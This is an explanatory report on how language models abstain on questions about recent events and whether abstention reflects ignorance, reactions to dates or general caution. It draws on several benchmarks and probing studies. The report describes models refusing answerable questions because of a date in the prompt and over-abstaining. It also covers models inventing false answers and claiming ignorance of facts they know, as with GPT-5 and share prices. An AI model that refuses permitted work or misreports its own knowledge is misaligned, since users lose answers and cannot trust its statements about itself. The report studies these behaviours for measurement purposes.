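Some real models resemble the extreme case on LLMLagBench, the set of dated news questions that Pęzik and colleagues use to locate training cutoffs. After its last drop in accuracy, Ministral 8B abstained on 92 per cent of the questions, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 95 per cent. But Ministral also abstained on 80 per cent of the whole set and averaged only 0.27 out of 2 on the older questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B abstained on 87 per cent of the set and knew so little that the algorithm found no drop in its accuracy. If they were tested only on recent questions, both models would seem excellent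 at recognising what they don't know.

Both models are small and probably never learned many of the older answers, so some of their abstentions on older questions may be justified. Counting all of these as over-abstention would then overstate how often the models abstain unnecessarily. Separating justified abstentions from unnecessary ones requires knowing what the model would have answered.

### Measuring whether a model declines the right questions

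Pan, Xu and colleagues use the term "knowledge-aware refusal" for declining the questions a model would get wrong and answering the ones it would get right. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model declines a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong if it has to answer. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline a harder question than an easier one, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

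A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so the test has two passes. In the first, the model may answer or decline each question. In the second, the model gets the declined questions again with a prompt that requires an answer. Each question then falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model declined it at first and whether its answer was wrong.

To estimate a correlation from these four counts, Pan, Xu and colleagues assume that each question has a hidden reluctance score and a hidden difficulty score, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The model declines if the reluctance score passes one cut-off and gets the question wrong if the difficulty score passes another. The observed rates of refusal and error determine the two cut-offs, and the estimate of *ρ* is the value that makes the four counts most likely. The index is then (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2).

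The calculation is simple if a model declines 200 of 400 questions and would get 200 of the 400 wrong. If refusals had nothing to do with knowledge, it would get about 100 of the declined questions wrong. If it would instead get 150 of them wrong, the share of all questions that it declined and would get wrong is 0.375. Because both rates are one half, both cut-offs are at the middle of the normal distribution, and that share equals 1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π). This gives a *ρ* of 0.71 and an index of 0.69.

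The index's main advantage is that it changes little when a prompt makes the model more cautious. Pan, Xu and colleagues gave five models SimpleQA questions with four system prompts, which ranged from encouraging answers to encouraging refusals. The table shows how much each measure varied across the prompts, as the average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

| Measure | Variation across four prompts |
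|---|---|
| Weighted score | 47% |
| Abstention rate | 39% |
| Accuracy | 31% |
| F-score | 22% |
| Refusal Index | 9% |

The index was less steady for Gemma 3 12B, at 23 per cent. The index agreed well (correlation 0.85) with a method that takes much more computation, in which the researchers asked each question 100 times and checked how well the frequency of refusals separated right answers from wrong ones.

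The results suggest that telling a model to be careful makes it decline more questions without making it much better at choosing which ones to decline. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in this ability among the 16 models tested, and a model's developer was a better predictor. Claude models and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy predicted, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse.

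The evidence for ranking individual models is weaker. Across eight test settings, agreement between the rankings was 0.47 for the index and 0.87 for accuracy. Perfect agreement would be 1, and random rankings would give 0.25. After the researchers removed the effects of accuracy and abstention rate, agreement was 0.49 for the index, while it fell to between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other measures. The index seems to capture something separate from knowledge and caution, but which model ranks first still depends a good deal on the questions.

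Pan, Xu and colleagues didn't test fresh questions, and the index can't work on a set that contains only fresh questions. A model forced to answer unguessable questions gets nearly all of them wrong, so difficulty hardly varies and the refusals have almost nothing to correlate with. The two-pass method still helps with a mix of fresh and older questions, because the second pass shows which of the older ones the model could have answered.

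### Abstention rates before and after training ends

LLMLagBench is well suited to measuring abstention because its prompt invites models to abstain and so doesn't imply that the user wants a guess. Pęzik and colleagues compare how often models abstained before and after the drops in the models' accuracy.

| Model | Abstained before the first drop | Abstained after the last drop | Answered entirely wrongly after the last drop |
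|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% | Under 3% |
| Grok-4 | 6.5% | 77.0% | At most 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9% | 32.2% | About 49–58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.6% | About 73–80% |

The last column is calculated from the other published figures. Gemma 3 4B attempted 87 per cent of the questions after its drop and averaged 0.14 points per question. It could have earned this average with full marks (2 points) on 7 per cent of the questions or half marks (1 point) on 14 per cent. Its other attempts, between 73 and 80 per cent of all the questions, must have scored zero. A user who asked this model about recent news would have received a false answer most of the time, even after telling it not to speculate.

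Claude Sonnet 4's abstention rate rose in two steps. It was 28.7 per cent on the oldest questions and 46.8 per cent on questions from between its two drops. Its rate on the oldest questions was much higher than Grok-4's, though the answers it attempted were about as good. Dividing each model's average score by its attempt rate gives about 1.75 points per attempt for Claude and 1.79 for Grok-4. Claude may have known less, or it may have withheld answers it could have given. A second pass with forced answers would show which.

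Of the 35 models, 34 have a measurable drop. Half of these abstained on at least 86 per cent of the questions after the drop, and thirteen abstained on more than 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both abstained on 99 per cent. Only five models abstained on fewer than half: the two Gemma models, the two GPT-OSS models and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral.

Not all of these questions were known unknowns. GPT-OSS-120B's 32.2 per cent, for example, includes questions from before its stated cutoff. A very high abstention rate could also look better than it is if the measured and stated cutoffs differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash's last drop came in June 2024, but its stated cutoff is January 2025. If its training data covered the months in between, some of its abstentions may have been unnecessary.

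Abstention rose similarly in a test that didn't invite it. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) built *TiEBe*, a set of more than 23,000 questions, from Wikipedia's pages on each year's notable events. It covers 22 countries and a worldwide category from 2015 to April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions from the news articles that the pages cite. The prompt told models to reply with "Answer:" followed by their answer, and didn't mention that they could say they didn't know. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but lower for events from 2023 to 2025, and most of the nine models abstained much more often on these later events.

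TiEBe's periods are too broad to show exactly how often models abstain on events after their cutoff. GPT-4.1's stated cutoff was mid-2024, so it could have learned the answers to many questions from the last period. Sabiá-3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, abstained unusually often even on events from before its cutoff, so its abstentions on recent events, like Ministral's, are weak evidence that it recognised a gap in its knowledge.

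### Model size and later training

Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models abstain less on events after their training and so make up more answers. Comparisons between pairs of models from the same family support this conclusion only modestly.

| Family | Smaller model | Abstained after last drop | Larger model | Abstained after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 13% | 27B | 46% |
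| GPT-OSS | 20B | 28% | 120B | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 81% | 70B | 86% |
| Amazon Nova | Lite | 86% | Pro | 91% |
| GPT-4o | mini | 96% | GPT-4o | 99% |
| Claude 3 | Haiku | 97% | Opus | 96% |

The larger model abstained more in five of the six pairs, but the difference was large only for Gemma. The two models in a pair have different measured cutoffs, so they faced somewhat different questions. Differences between families are much larger. Llama 3.1 8B abstained far more often than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 15 times as many parameters.

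Training after the main phase probably affects abstention more than model size does. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters and the same stated and measured cutoffs, but Llama 3.3 abstained on 96 per cent of the questions after its last drop and Llama 3.1 on 86 per cent. DeepSeek-V3-0324 abstained on 93 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from the same base, abstained on 61 per cent. This fits AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning training reduces abstention, though it is only one pair of models.

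Pęzik and colleagues describe a case in which further training made a model abstain much less often. Mistral Small 3.2 declined to answer nearly all their questions about 2025 and got all 15 of its attempts wrong. A Polish version of the model, trained further on new text and instructions, answered much more often. It scored zero on 81 per cent of the questions about events after its cutoff, but it gained some points through guesses and judging errors, so the further training would look like an improvement if only accuracy were measured.

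Kalai and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why later training should matter so much. In pretraining, the main phase of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a model has never read someone's birthday, all 365 dates look like plausible text and it can't tell which one is right.

Their argument turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability, and tests it on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate, as long as the model's probabilities are well calibrated overall and false statements far outnumber true ones. For facts that follow no pattern, the classifier may do little better than chance, which raises the lower bound towards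 100 per cent. A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

The answer to a truly fresh question does not appear in any training text. By this argument, a model that has only been pretrained will tend to invent an answer, and later training has to teach it to say "I don't know" instead. Developers do this in different ways and to different degrees, which would explain why the measured abstention rates range from 13 to 99 per cent.

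### How the prompt and the judge affect the rate

An abstention rate depends on both the model and the prompt. When Pan, Xu and colleagues tested four prompts, the difference between Gemma 3 12B's highest and lowest abstention rates was about twice its average rate. LLMLagBench explicitly warns models against speculation, which probably produces more abstentions than most users would see. The most natural comparison for its results would be with a plain question and no instructions, as an ordinary user would type it.

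The language of a question can also change how often a model abstains. When Almeida and colleagues translated TiEBe's questions about non-English-speaking countries into local languages, Qwen 2 72B lost more accuracy than any other model, largely because it declined many more questions. It may recall facts less well in those languages, or it may decline more often even when it can recall the answer.

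Abstention rates also depend on how well the judge recognises an abstention. Pęzik and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to label abstentions in a separate run from the scoring. They report kappas for the scores from 0 to 2, which don't show how accurate the abstention labels are. Most of the labels are probably right, because the prompt gives models an exact phrase to use when abstaining. Evasive replies, which the judge also counts as abstentions, are harder to classify.

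In TiEBe, the judge had to mark refusals as incorrect and could give only "yes" or "no" as a verdict. It agreed with a human on 88.5 per cent of 200 answers, accepting 53.0 per cent as correct where the human accepted 58.5 per cent, but this agreement rate doesn't measure how well it separated abstentions from wrong answers.

Judging errors can make high abstention rates look lower and low ones look higher. If a judge recognises 90 per cent of abstentions and mistakes 5 per cent of real answers for abstentions, it will report a rate of 86 per cent for a model that truly abstains on 95 per cent of questions, and 13.5 per cent for one that abstains on 10 per cent. The judge can have missed few of Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstentions, because the reported rate is 99 per cent, but real answers mistaken for abstentions could account for a noticeable part of Gemma 3 4B's 12.6 per cent.

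### Current models on general facts

LLMLagBench's published rates are for models from 2025 and earlier. AA-Omniscience, a general knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives a broader picture of current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in subjects including law, health, business and software engineering. The questions aren't chosen for being recent, so a model may have learned the answer to any of them.

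Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is nearly the same as the wrong share. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted.

The rates in October and November 2026 varied widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort in late October. Two Google models at high effort had lower rates, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

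A hallucination rate of 59 per cent means that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59 per cent of the questions it didn't get fully right, not that 59 per cent of its answers are wrong. How often a model is wrong overall also depends on its accuracy. The firm's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is the penalty rule with a threshold of 50 per cent. With accuracy *a* and hallucination rate *h*, the net score is *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), so any two of the three figures give the third.

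| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | About 65% | About 17% | About 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | About 22% | About 10% | About 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model when Artificial Analysis compiled these scores, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. They would tie if each wrong answer lost a little over half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 35 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher with a smaller penalty, and Gemini 4 Carbon with a larger one.

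Models have improved on this test. When it launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, so their net scores were negative. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59 per cent, two months later, may be a step back. The comparison isn't exact, because in October the firm released version 1.1 of the test, which removed questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' net scores but should have affected the hallucination rate much less, since the rate leaves out questions that a model answers correctly.

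These rates can't stand in for results on fresh questions, because LLMLagBench's figures suggest that models respond differently to missing knowledge depending on the age of the event. When GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 4B lacked an answer, they were more likely to admit it if the event was recent. Of the questions that GPT-OSS-120B either declined or got entirely wrong, it gave wrong answers to 79 to 91 per cent for events before its drop in accuracy and 60 to 64 per cent for events after it. For Gemma 3 4B, the share fell from over 99 per cent to about 86 per cent.

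## Whether abstention reflects ignorance or a reaction to dates

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o abstained on 99 per cent of LLMLagBench's questions about events after the point where their accuracy dropped. Questions about recent events usually name a recent date, so the models may have abstained because they saw the date rather than because they recognised that they didn't know the answer.

### Three explanations

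A model may abstain on a question about an event after its training because it detects that it has no memory of the fact, which this section calls a memory check. A recent date may instead trigger the abstention, whether or not the model knows the answer (a date reaction). Or the model may abstain readily on all questions (general caution).

All three lead to a high abstention rate on fresh questions but to different behaviour on older facts, so fresh questions alone can't separate them.

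| Cause of abstention | Fresh question | Obscure old fact the model lacks | Old fact the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory check | Abstains | Abstains | Answers |
| Date reaction | Abstains | Invents an answer | Answers |
| General caution | Abstains | Abstains | Often abstains |

A model can abstain for both reasons. Reacting to dates is also somewhat useful, because a model that has learned roughly when its training ended is right to decline questions about later events. But it doesn't help when a question doesn't reveal its date, such as "Who runs this company?", or when the model lacks a fact for reasons unrelated to dates.

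*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly distinguishes question-side information, such as a question's subject and format, which is the same for every model, from model-side information, such as whether a particular model has the knowledge, which differs between models. The paper counts only the use of model-side information as self-awareness. A date falls between the two because it appears in the question, but whether it is too late depends on the model's cutoff.

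To abstain because a question mentions a recent date, a model needs some sense of which years are recent. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found such a sense in models' choice of verb tense. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there", varied the year, and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. They treated the first year for which present and future verbs were more likely as the model's implicit current year. Across 13 models that had only been through pretraining, this year differed from the training cutoff by ten months on average.

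A prompt hardly changes this implicit year. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different current year in the system prompt, models repeated it on request in 94.6 per cent of cases, but their verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7 per cent. In one model, OLMo2-7B, they could switch the tense by changing the model's internal representation of the year along a single direction. A model can thus sort years into past and future without recalling any event from them. The researchers didn't test abstention, so this is only a possible explanation for why a model might abstain in reaction to a date.

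### ConfabQA: obscure facts from before the cutoff

Kazei's question set, ConfabQA, includes obscure old facts, which are needed to tell whether a model abstains because it lacks the answer or because of the date in the question. It has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the training cutoff, 153 are about obscure facts from before it, and 488 are about later events. A typical obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). The answer was probably in the training data, but a small model is likely to get it wrong.

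Kazei's main test subject was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff (143) | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff (153) | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff (488) | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model failed two thirds of the obscure questions and never abstained on any of them. It told Kazei that Konrad Adenauer was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, when the answer is Willy Brandt. It abstained on 37 per cent of the later questions that it didn't get right. At that rate it would have abstained on about 58 of its 156 failures on older questions, so chance can't explain why it never did.

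We would expect this result if abstention is a reaction to dates. The old questions often name a year too, so the trigger must be a recent year rather than any year. Nearly all the abstentions also open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", which fits this explanation.

In some of these abstentions, the model doesn't admit ignorance. When asked who became Treasury Secretary in January 2025, it replied that there was no Secretary of the Treasury as of that month. Qwen3-1.7B, which also judged the answers, labelled this false statement an abstention. A stricter grader, Google's Deep Research tool, marked 38 of the 147 abstentions as wrong answers and counted 121 abstentions across all the answers.

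### When date and correctness coincide

ConfabQA also addresses a problem in research on what models represent internally. If a test contains only easy old questions and fresh ones, the model gets most of the old ones right and most of the fresh ones wrong, so the questions it fails are nearly the same set as the recent ones. A researcher who finds that a model's internal state predicts its errors may then have found only that the state encodes the question's date. Obscure old questions separate error from recency, because the model fails most of them even though they are old.

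Kazei trained simple classifiers on the text of the questions alone, and they correctly classified questions as from before or after the cutoff about 95 per cent of the time. He therefore tested whether the model's internal state predicts abstention better than the question's text does. He trained another simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside the model after it had read the question and before it produced a word. The probe had to separate the questions the model would decline from those it would answer wrongly.

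| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on later questions it didn't get right | 37% | 55% | 98% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 89.4% | 83.9% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy of the best text classifier | 82.0% | 67.6% | 93.6% |
| Advantage of the probe (points) | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |

The probe did clearly better for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama, its advantage was within the normal variation between test runs, partly because Llama declined so many questions that always predicting "abstains" was 91.9 per cent accurate. When Kazei used only questions from after the cutoff, the probe's advantage for Qwen rose to 9.6 points, so something other than the visible wording influences which recent questions Qwen declines.

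Kazei translated the probe's direction back into words, and the ten closest matches were all versions of "as", the first word of most of Qwen's abstentions. He concludes that the probe detects a commitment to starting the answer in a certain way rather than general self-knowledge.

He then tested the direction by pushing the model's internal state along it. On 30 recent questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, a strong push made 97 to 100 per cent of the replies open like an abstention, but only 30 per cent were abstentions. The rest gave an answer. For example, the model had originally said that Luis Llosa directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, whose director is Jacques Audiard. After the push, its reply began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez. Forcing the reply to begin with "As", without the push, produced abstentions 37 per cent of the time.

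Pushing Qwen the opposite way turned 77 per cent of its original abstentions into wrong answers and very few into correct ones. Its abstentions were therefore mostly justified, even if a date triggered them.

### Llama's abstentions on older questions

Llama 3.2 3B behaved differently from Qwen. It got 81 per cent of the older questions right and failed the other 57, and Kazei's percentages imply that it abstained on about 25 of those. If it had been reacting only to dates, it would not have abstained on any of the older questions.

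The difference is larger on PopQA, a set of Wikidata questions that don't refer to recent events. Llama declined 62.9 per cent of them and Qwen 1.7 per cent, though the two models answered about the same share correctly (16.4 and 15.6 per cent). A memory check explains Llama's behaviour better than general caution does, because Llama declined only about 25 of the 296 older questions on ConfabQA. Kazei suggests the difference comes from training. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to decline questions they had been answering confidently but wrongly, and the technical reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step.

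Llama still abstained on 98 per cent of its failures on later questions but only about 44 per cent of its failures on older ones. The gap could come from a reaction to dates on top of the memory check, or from partial memories. Llama has read nothing about events after its training, but it has probably read something about most of the older subjects, and partial knowledge can produce a confident wrong answer. Its lower abstention rate on older failures is therefore weaker evidence of a reaction to dates than Qwen's failure to abstain on any of them.

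Kazei also describes earlier research on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku that suggests how a memory check might work. Those models abstained by default, and internal features that respond to familiar names suppressed the abstention. Such a check would test whether the model recognises the name in a question, not whether it has the particular fact. It would therefore work well for questions about unknown people but badly for questions about new events in a famous person's life.

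ConfabQA has serious limits. It is one author's work, and it tests models with only 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than those most people use. No one checked the answers to 400 of the 488 later questions before the experiments. An automated check afterwards flagged 22 questions as having a wrong answer or a false premise, 43 as ambiguous, and 63 groups as near-duplicates. The set's own records also date the facts behind 107 of the later questions to before its stated cutoff of September 2024. Wrong answers in the key don't affect the main finding, because they don't change whether a model abstained. A bigger limit is that nearly every later question names a year, so ConfabQA can't show how Qwen would respond to later questions that don't.

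### FinDendro: claims of knowledge about dated figures

Qian and colleagues studied much larger models with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts include monthly statistics such as inflation, the month-end share prices of 50 companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. For each fact, one prompt asked only for the value and offered four options, or three for interest rates. Another, separate prompt listed every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". A model that picks the second version disclaims knowledge of the fact, which is close to abstaining, except that it still has to name a value.

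The design measures both what a model knows about a fact and what it says it knows. The 1,340 facts used to measure knowledge exclude figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Chance accuracy on these facts is about 27 per cent. The table separates the facts into those before and after each model's measured cutoff.

| Model | Disclaimed before the cutoff | Right on these | Disclaimed after the cutoff | Right on these |
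|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 31% | 78% | 27% |

GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of all 231 facts from after its cutoff. But it also disclaimed knowledge of 46 per cent of the earlier facts, and it chose the right value for three quarters of those. After correction for guessing, this means it had learned about two thirds of them. For instance, it disclaimed knowledge of Intel's closing price in January 2021 and then gave the correct price, $55.51, as a guess.

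GPT-4o disclaimed even more of the earlier facts, but it was right on only 37 per cent of them, so most of those disclaimers were justified. A disclaimer is therefore a much better sign of ignorance from GPT-4o than from GPT-5.

GPT-5's disclaimers may be less false than they look. The options were about one typical monthly change apart, so a model that remembered roughly where Intel's shares stood could often pick the right one without knowing the exact price. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5 per cent of the share prices, though it got 59 per cent right, whereas for interest-rate decisions the models' claims came much closer to their accuracy. GPT-5 seems to have learned not to claim to know exact share prices, which is a reaction to the subject of the question, much as other abstentions may be reactions to its date.

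### Claims that outlast knowledge

Llama-3.3-70B provides FinDendro's best evidence that a model's sense of its cutoff can differ from what it remembers. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. If its claims had depended on a memory check, they should have ended when its accuracy did, but they ended closer to its stated cutoff of December 2023. The gap was still six to seven quarters when Qian and colleagues changed the threshold that defines the end of knowledge. For GPT-5, the end of knowledge and the stated cutoff coincide, so its results can't show which of the two its claims follow.

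Llama's claims also end near the date at which smaller Llama models switch tense in the study by van Adrichem and colleagues. The three Llama models they tested switched at April 2023 when the prompt included a month. This may be a coincidence, and they didn't test the 70-billion-parameter model.

In another experiment, Qian and colleagues asked models to predict the same values twice, first without a date and then with an instruction to assume that today was the last day of the month before and to answer as they would on that date. GPT-5's claims of knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, while its accuracy went from 76 to 75 per cent. Llama's claims fell from 63 per cent to zero and GPT-4o's from 33 to 4 per cent, also with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37 to 46 per cent.

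A date can therefore change what a model says about its knowledge without changing the knowledge. But this experiment is weak evidence that models misjudge themselves. Nobody on 31 May 2023 could have known the inflation rate for June, so GPT-5 was following the instruction when it said it didn't know the rate. The result is more useful as a warning against treating such a disclaimer as proof that the model hasn't seen the outcome.

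### Evidence that the claims track knowledge

FinDendro also contains evidence that abstention involves a memory check. Qian and colleagues compared accuracy on claimed and disclaimed facts from the same period, using five-year blocks before 2021 and half-years after that. The date can't explain much of the difference in accuracy within such a period.

| Model | Right on claimed facts | Right on disclaimed facts | Gap within periods (points) |
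|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 34% | 39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58% | 29% | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 61% | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 48% | 8 |

All four gaps are too large to be due to chance. When GPT-5 claimed to know a value, it was almost always right. Its claims to know are therefore informative, though its disclaimers are less so. The smaller Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71 per cent of the facts, with an accuracy of 36 per cent, and its gap of 6 points could be due to chance.

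The gaps may overstate how well the models check individual memories, because the comparison holds the period constant but not the type of fact. GPT-5 was less accurate on share prices than on other types of fact, and it hardly ever claimed to know one. A model that followed a general rule of claiming to know interest-rate decisions but not share prices would show a gap without checking whether it remembered the particular fact. Repeating the comparison within each type of fact would show how much of the gap comes from such rules.

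### When the date in the prompt causes refusals

Experiments that vary the date in the system prompt while keeping the question the same show most clearly that a date alone can make a model decline to answer. *The Date You Didn't Set* tested six open models on ordinary benchmarks in school subjects, mathematics, programming and instruction following, where the right answer doesn't depend on today's date. It sampled realistic dates and also searched about 3.7 million possible dates for those that changed a model's replies the most.

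The worst dates found lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by up to 36.5 percentage points. Its refusals included remarks such as "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". For Llama 3.2 3B, refusals made up 61 per cent of the answers that changed from right to wrong on two of the benchmarks. The model had answered the same questions correctly under a normal date, so it still had the knowledge and refused only because of the date.

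The cutoff date printed in Llama's prompt contributes to the effect. The harmful dates for Llama 3.2 3B were in 1941 and 1963, long before the printed cutoff. Moving the cutoff before those dates removed most of the loss. But moving it to the year 3000, which still left the dates earlier than the cutoff, also removed 40 to 61 per cent of the loss, so this mismatch isn't the whole cause. The exact date matters too. In tests that fixed the day at 14 July and used different years from 1 to 9999, Llama 3.1 8B lost at most 5.2 points on the two benchmarks checked.

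Realistic dates had much less effect. No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models compared with the baseline date, and the four models from other developers showed no significant loss even with the worst dates. The study shows that models can react to dates, but not that these reactions are likely to cause most abstentions in everyday use. It also changed the date in the system prompt, whereas with questions about events after training, the date is usually in the question itself.

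### Invented names as a test without dates

If recent dates alone triggered abstention, models would rarely abstain on unanswerable questions unrelated to recent events. To create such questions for *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appear in Dolma, a collection of text with more than two trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They asked models whether each one exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. The correct response is always to abstain or to say that no such thing exists.

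| Answered as if the invented entity were real | Whether it exists | What it means | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (low reasoning) | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

Llama 3.1 8B abstained on at least 92 per cent of each type, so it doesn't need a recent date to abstain. The Llama 3.1 models also abstained far more than the GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 models on LLMLagBench, so the same cause seems to make a model family admit ignorance in both settings.

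General caution accounts for some of the abstention on invented concepts. Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts, each of which appears at least 500 times in the Dolma corpus. Most models abstained much more often on invented concepts than on real ones, but the models that did best on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more often on real ones.

A model can be able to check whether something exists and still fail to do so when answering a question about it. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked directly whether an invented entity exists, it treated the entity as real only 5 per cent of the time. When it was asked where such an entity was located or took place, it accepted the question's premise that the entity was real and supplied an answer 80 per cent of the time. So a model that wrongly answers a question about events after its training may still have been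 able to register its ignorance.

A model can reject an invented name such as "Dock Hill miners' strike" because it is unfamiliar, but fresh questions often concern familiar people. Jung and Gonen found that models treat invented concepts much like real but very rare ones, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for rare concepts and at 0.32 with those for common ones. Results from invented names therefore probably extend to obscure real subjects, but not to new facts about famous ones.

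### A design that separates the explanations

The evidence so far points to different causes in different models. Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions seem to be a reaction to dates, while Llama 3.2 3B's seem to depend partly on whether it remembers the answer. GPT-5's disclaimers seem to be partly a habitual response to certain kinds of figures. None of these experiments asked the same question about a post-training event both with and without the date. A test that did so, and also varied the event's age and whether the model knows the answer, could measure each cause in a single model.

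| Question | Example | Memory check | Date reaction | General caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, known, no recent date | Who was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974? | Answers | Answers | Often abstains |
| Old, known, recent date added | As of December 2026, who was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974? | Answers | Abstains | Often abstains |
| Old, unknown, no recent date | An obscure award winner from the 1960s | Abstains | Invents an answer | Abstains |
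| Late date, known | Which city will host the 2028 Summer Olympics? | Answers | Abstains | Often abstains |
| New, unknown, dated | A fresh question that gives the date of the event | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
| New, unknown, undated | The same question without the date | Abstains | Invents an answer | Abstains |

Unlike most tests, the Olympics question can distinguish ignorance from a reaction to dates. The event takes place after any current model's training, but the choice of Los Angeles was public years earlier, so a model that declines to answer is reacting to the date.

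Questions about events after a model's training are harder to write without dates. *SEAT* (2025), a paper on updating models without losing their ability to abstain, includes an undated question that asks when the Chinese actor Wang Xing was rescued after going missing at the Thailand-Myanmar border. The answer is 7 January 2025. The tested model replied that it couldn't find any information about such a disappearance. It can't have been reacting to an explicit date, but it may have reacted to an unfamiliar name, and one example can't establish a pattern.

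Even without a date, a question can reveal that an event is recent, for example by mentioning "the second Trump administration." Experimenters could check for such clues by training a text classifier like Kazei's on the undated questions. If it can't distinguish old questions from new ones better than chance, the wording probably contains no strong clue. Experimenters should also match old and new questions for how familiar the names are, since otherwise the comparison couldn't separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of unknown names.

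Experimenters can find old facts that a model lacks by asking each question in several wordings, requiring an answer and allowing reasoning each time, and keeping the questions it always gets wrong. Repetition is needed because a single error may only be a failure of recall. The system prompt should stay the same throughout and contain neither a current date nor a training cutoff, unless the experimenters want to vary these separately.

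Scoring also needs to separate ignorance from a reaction to dates. The judge that Kirichenko and colleagues use gives "I have no record of this person" and "this is after my cutoff" the same label, which is reasonable only for measuring how often models abstain. Recording the stated reason would help, but only as supplementary evidence, because a model's explanation may not match what caused its reply.

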